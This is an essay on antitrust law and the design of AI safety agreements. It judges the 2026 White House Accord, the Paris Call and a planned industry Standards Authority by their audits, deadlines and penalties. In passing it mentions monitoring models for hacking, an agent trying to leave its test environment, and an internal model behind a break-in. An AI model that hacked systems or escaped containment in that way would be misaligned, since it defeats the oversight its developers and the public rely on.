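*Advance review* suits a testing accord best. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Most of the experts in the Chamber's survey opposed an exemption. Several of them wanted this kind of guidance, and one stressed that it must be prompt. In 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days, so quick answers are possible. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise writes that existing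 routes leave companies more room than the debate over a waiver suggests.

A letter doesn't stop a competitor from suing, although a court may find the agency's reasoning persuasive. The developers would also have to show officials an actual text, which is useful because vague plans are harder to approve. In September the Justice Department was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes the department's guidance of 3 December, which deals with how companies control their AI and comply with existing laws.

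A *statutory safe harbour* would protect members in private lawsuits too. On 23 July, Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which addresses how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reports that it would let companies exchange information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. A supporter quoted in a press release from the Office of Sen. Banks (2026) says it covers only good-faith security work and doesn't excuse anticompetitive conduct. On this description, the bill would protect companies that share warnings, but not companies that agree to slow down together.

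Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Congress had still not settled the final bill on 1 December, and lawmakers were trying to add chip restrictions to it.

Felstead would go further and amend the research act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. The limits would need a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and would be public, temporary and open to review. These conditions would exclude the two-year launch cycle in the example above, which has no trigger and no end. They would work only if someone other than the members decided whether the trigger had occurred.

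*Government convening* can avoid much of the problem if each developer deals with officials instead of its rivals. CAISI already does this through separate testing agreements with five developers. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 extended the approach. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the order lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release and sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but creates no licence requirement. Officials still have to avoid passing one company's launch plans to another.

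The Defense Production Act offers a less familiar route for agreements between companies. The president can sponsor a voluntary agreement for national defence, which the Act defines broadly, and companies that follow it get a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive plan would achieve the same purpose. An agreement on cyber risks might qualify. An agreement to slow AI development would need a president who wanted one, and Trump has preferred to leave development largely alone.

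*An independent standards body* has to be independent in practice. In the 1980s, the largest American maker of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, faced competition from plastic. A private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many governments adopted as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, and the proposal lost 394 to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the packed vote as protected lobbying.

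In July, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the regulator would take input from industry. Any such body should cap the votes of any one group of companies, publish the reasons for its decisions, and fix its thresholds before anyone knows how the next models score.

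Congress could instead impose the duties itself, so rivals would not need to agree on them. The FRONTIER Act, the safety part of the Obernolte-Trahan framework, would require risk plans, incident reports and independent reviews. By December, Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte. On 19 November, three other representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would add civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself". Neither proposal was law at the start of December, and unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January.

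### Admitting smaller and open-weight developers

One remedy for free-riding is to charge outsiders or withhold benefits from them. States can do this with tariffs and import rules, but companies that jointly refuse to deal with a competitor risk being accused of an illegal boycott. The risk is greatest when the competitor needs what the companies are withholding and has no fair way to join. Companies that form an accord should therefore publish its admission criteria, accept any developer that meets them, decide on applications by a fixed date, and have someone independent of the members hear appeals. They should also share urgent safety warnings with everyone, since a rival with an unpatched flaw endangers the public whether or not it has joined.

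Open criteria do not help a developer that can't afford to meet them. Suppose proper tests cost $20 million per developer. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year, and half for one that takes in $40 million. If both paid into a common fund for their tests in proportion to revenue, the small developer would contribute about $160,000 and the large one about $39.8 million. The large developer may resent this, but in return it gets a competitor whose models have passed the same tests.

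*Lighter duties* are simpler, but it is hard to decide who should get them. A revenue threshold like the $500 million in the June draft is easy to check, but a new company with rich investors and few customers could build a very dangerous model while staying below it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act instead bases duties on what a system can do. That fits the danger better but requires a test to find out which developers are covered. An accord could use both measures, basing the tests on capability and using revenue to decide who pays for them. A small developer whose models are far below the frontier would need only a short screening test.

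Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, can't monitor every user or withdraw a model after release, so a rule that requires either would exclude them whatever their models can do. Exempting them would be just as bad, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. The accord could instead require one demanding test before release, with the safeguards removed and with further training of the kind a determined user might attempt. Developers could release a model that stayed below the danger limit without monitoring it afterwards, but they could not offer one that exceeded the limit for download. Open-weight developers would reasonably want a say in setting that limit.

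## Judging three agreements of 2026 by these standards

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies signed one safety agreement in Washington and another in Paris, and three of them were planning a standards body. OpenAI and Anthropic take part in all three projects. Google joined the two American ones, Microsoft signed only in Paris, and Meta signed only in Washington. Nothing published about these projects indicates a limit on how fast a developer may advance, so they require much less of their members than the pacing agreements that Amodei and others have called for.

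### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and has the drier formal title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses. Each company promises four layers of control:

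1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody acts on them.

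The companies also agreed to meet and develop standards and best practices. They accepted that lawmakers might later turn these steps into law, and promised to carry them out either way. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the signatories named no penalty for breaking it.

The first layer is better than it might look because it applies during training and explicitly includes hacking by the model itself. It could therefore cover an internal model like the one behind the July break-in.

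The audit is the weak point because the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends. Suppose one company's software blocks any agent that tries to leave its test environment, while another's only records the attempt in a log that somebody reads once a month. If both systems work as designed, both companies pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories have neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

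On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates for some of these steps, according to CNA (2026). (The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI.)

| Deadline | What the companies agreed | What would be enough to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Assigning some staff |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract |
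| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | A public announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | A document, which could differ from company to company |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | An attempt to arrange the meeting |

These dates are an improvement, because anyone can ask on 1 January who a company's auditor is. But none of them is a deadline for completing an audit, so a company could meet them all before its auditor had examined a single model. The companies were least firm about the board meeting, which is odd because a committee could hold one by video in an afternoon.

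The government will have a good opportunity to follow up. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due by 1 February 2027, the day after the last deadline. The officials could easily list what each company has done, though nobody has promised that they will.

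### The Paris Call

On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports the French presidency's claim that this was the first declaration to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response. That claim is hard to reconcile with the commitments 16 companies made in Seoul two years earlier.

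It is unclear exactly who signed the Paris Call, because two governments published different lists. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI and all the civil-society signatories. The Call was open to new endorsements, which would explain the additions but not the omissions.

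The wording differs too. In the Dutch copy and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian copy omits "verification". The omission has little practical effect, because no later clause explains who would verify what, but the signatories of an agreement should be able to point to one authentic text.

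The firmest promises are about disclosure and shutdown. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. Everyone agrees to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and to create a public repository.

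Some of these promises are weaker than they first appear. Developers must have a way to shut a model down, but no clause describes when they must use it. The words "within their control" also exclude copies that other people have downloaded, and signatories such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish the weights of some of their models. Developers only acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from such copies, and the importance of addressing it.

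The testing clause has more hedges than any other. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company can therefore keep this promise by carrying on as before. The Call would have permitted much tighter limits on access than those in the four embedded assessments OpenAI announced a week later.

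On warnings, the signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They do not define a serious incident or set a time limit for reporting one.

The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. In the EU, this commitment mostly repeats a duty that developers already have under the AI Act. In the United States, where neither of the main federal safety bills had become law, it adds very little.

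The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. BetaKit questioned how effective the commitments could be without the two countries that lead the AI race. Britain's signature is more encouraging because Britain had rejected the vaguer Paris statement of February 2025, and one would expect a sincere objector to sign a somewhat more detailed text.

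CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc adds that it contains no shared limits on risk. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes a similar criticism from Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa. He objected to nothing in the statement but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up. Governments and companies were unlikely to agree on penalties at a single meeting, but they could have appointed somebody to check on progress and did not.

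### The planned Standards Authority, and FINRA

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

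Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the group would reportedly set standards for testing before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not set out any enforcement powers. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

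In early December, the authority was still a plan, with no public charter or announced launch. Any judgement of it therefore relies on press reports from September, and the founders may have changed their minds since.

The model for the plan is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA depends heavily on the government for its power, since federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules, can overturn its disciplinary decisions, and hears appeals from firms it refuses to admit. FINRA's own staff examine the firms, so a firm can't shop around for a lenient examiner. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and expulsion usually puts the firm out of business.

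Government supervision also protects the members from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws did not apply to commission rates that stock exchanges had fixed under the SEC's supervision. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no such protection for a body they ran themselves, and critics already accuse them of forming a cartel.

If Congress required AI developers to join a private authority, it would presumably also need an agency to oversee that authority, as the SEC oversees FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't hold that much power by itself.

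Despite its powers, FINRA failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud. Its staff and those of its predecessor examined his brokerage for years, but he ran the fraud through an advisory business outside their authority. An AI authority that tests models only before release could similarly miss models used only inside a company. It might never have tested the internal model behind the July break-in.

### The same questions for all three

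In this table, "not stated" means that the published text is silent or, for the Standards Authority, that the September reports are.

| Question | White House Accord | Paris Call | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is missing? | Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers | The United States and China; Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and all Chinese developers | Every developer except Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
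| What do outsiders gain? | They avoid the audits and share any rise in public trust | They can read the published findings without publishing any | They avoid the tests and any fees |
| Can outsiders check the terms? | Some of the December dates, but not the quality of the controls | Publication, once a format exists; testing and shutdown, hardly at all | Not stated |
| Who picks the tester? | Each company | Not stated | The authority would certify auditors; who chooses among them is not stated |
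| How would a breach come to light? | Through the company's own team and auditor, who report to its board | Perhaps through whistleblowers; otherwise not stated | Perhaps through incident reports; otherwise not stated |
| What would a breach cost? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Must members disclose side deals? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can newcomers join? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

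After the Accord, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed themselves. That is true only if Microsoft and Amazon don't count as major labs. It is unclear why Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris. A general dislike of European rules could explain Meta's absence better than Google's, since Google has signed the EU Code and Meta has not.

The lack of stated penalties matters most for the Accord, because its signatories include so many of the leading developers. If secretly neglecting its controls gains a company 30 units, and exposure would bring only embarrassment, equivalent to losing 5, then by the formula for deterrence the chance of exposure has to be at least 86%. The actual loss may be larger, because the Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that broke their published privacy promises and could in principle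 do the same over a false claim about AI audits. But a promise has to be fairly precise before anyone can prove that a company lied about keeping it.

None of the three agreements has a known rule on side deals, although the US government is both a party to the Accord and an important customer of several signatories. If a department asked a company to skip a control on a classified model, nobody would have to tell the other five companies or the public. The Accord's board committees would be a natural place to record such requests.

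The projects could strengthen one another. The Accord requires an auditor but provides no way to judge an auditor's quality, and the Standards Authority would certify auditors. But the six companies have to hire their auditors by 31 December, and the authority may not exist until 2027. By then, its three founders will already have auditors under contract and a reason to want them certified.

### Where each is weakest, and what would help most

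The White House Accord is most open to *joining without complying*. A signatory could meet every deadline with weak controls and an undemanding auditor, then cite the Accord whenever a customer asked about safety. The most useful change would be a single public list of minimum controls for all six companies. They already have to produce minimum standards by 31 January, so they would write one document together instead of six separately.

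There is stronger evidence for having someone other than the companies assign and pay the auditors. That was part of the reform that made pollution audits in Gujarat much more honest. But Gujarat already had pollution limits for the auditors to measure against. Without a common minimum, even an honest auditor would have to pass the company that reads its log once a month. The choice of auditor is therefore the next thing to fix once the list exists. Six rivals might well agree on a weak list, but making it public would at least let critics see its weaknesses.

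*Stalling* is the greater danger for the Paris Call. Its most useful parts (the common evaluation framework, the reporting format, the repository and the possible incident mechanism) still need negotiating, and the signatories set no dates and appointed no chair. A participant that wanted delay could support more technical work indefinitely without opposing anything. Free-riding by outsiders is probably a smaller problem than the table suggests, because a developer that reads the repository without contributing takes nothing away from the signatories.

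The most useful change to the Call's text would be to add a date on which a named body publishes what each signatory has done. The international network of AI safety institutes is an obvious candidate, since the signatories already recognise its role in making test results comparable. Because the Seoul frameworks were public documents with a deadline, anyone could see which companies had published nothing. American and Chinese signatures would matter more than any deadline, but the drafters cannot obtain them by changing the text.

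The Standards Authority is most vulnerable to *holding out*. Meta or SpaceXAI can stay out and let the three founders pay for the tests, as the outsiders do in Barrett's model.

Each founder can also press the other two for easier standards by threatening to leave. If the authority cost $300 million a year and the founders split the bill equally, one departure would raise each remaining founder's share from $100 million to $150 million. The standards would also no longer cover one of the best-known developers. A brokerage firm can't credibly make that threat to FINRA, which has thousands of other members and a law that requires them to stay.

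The authority would benefit most from a similar law that made meeting its standards a condition of selling frontier models in the United States. The law would also have to require a federal agency to approve those standards, since otherwise it would let three companies write the rules for their competitors. The stalled executive order suggests such a law is unlikely soon. Until then, the Accord's signatories could agree to replace their auditors with certified ones once the authority exists. That would give Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI a reason to deal with the authority, although any of them could still drop a certified auditor whose findings it disliked.
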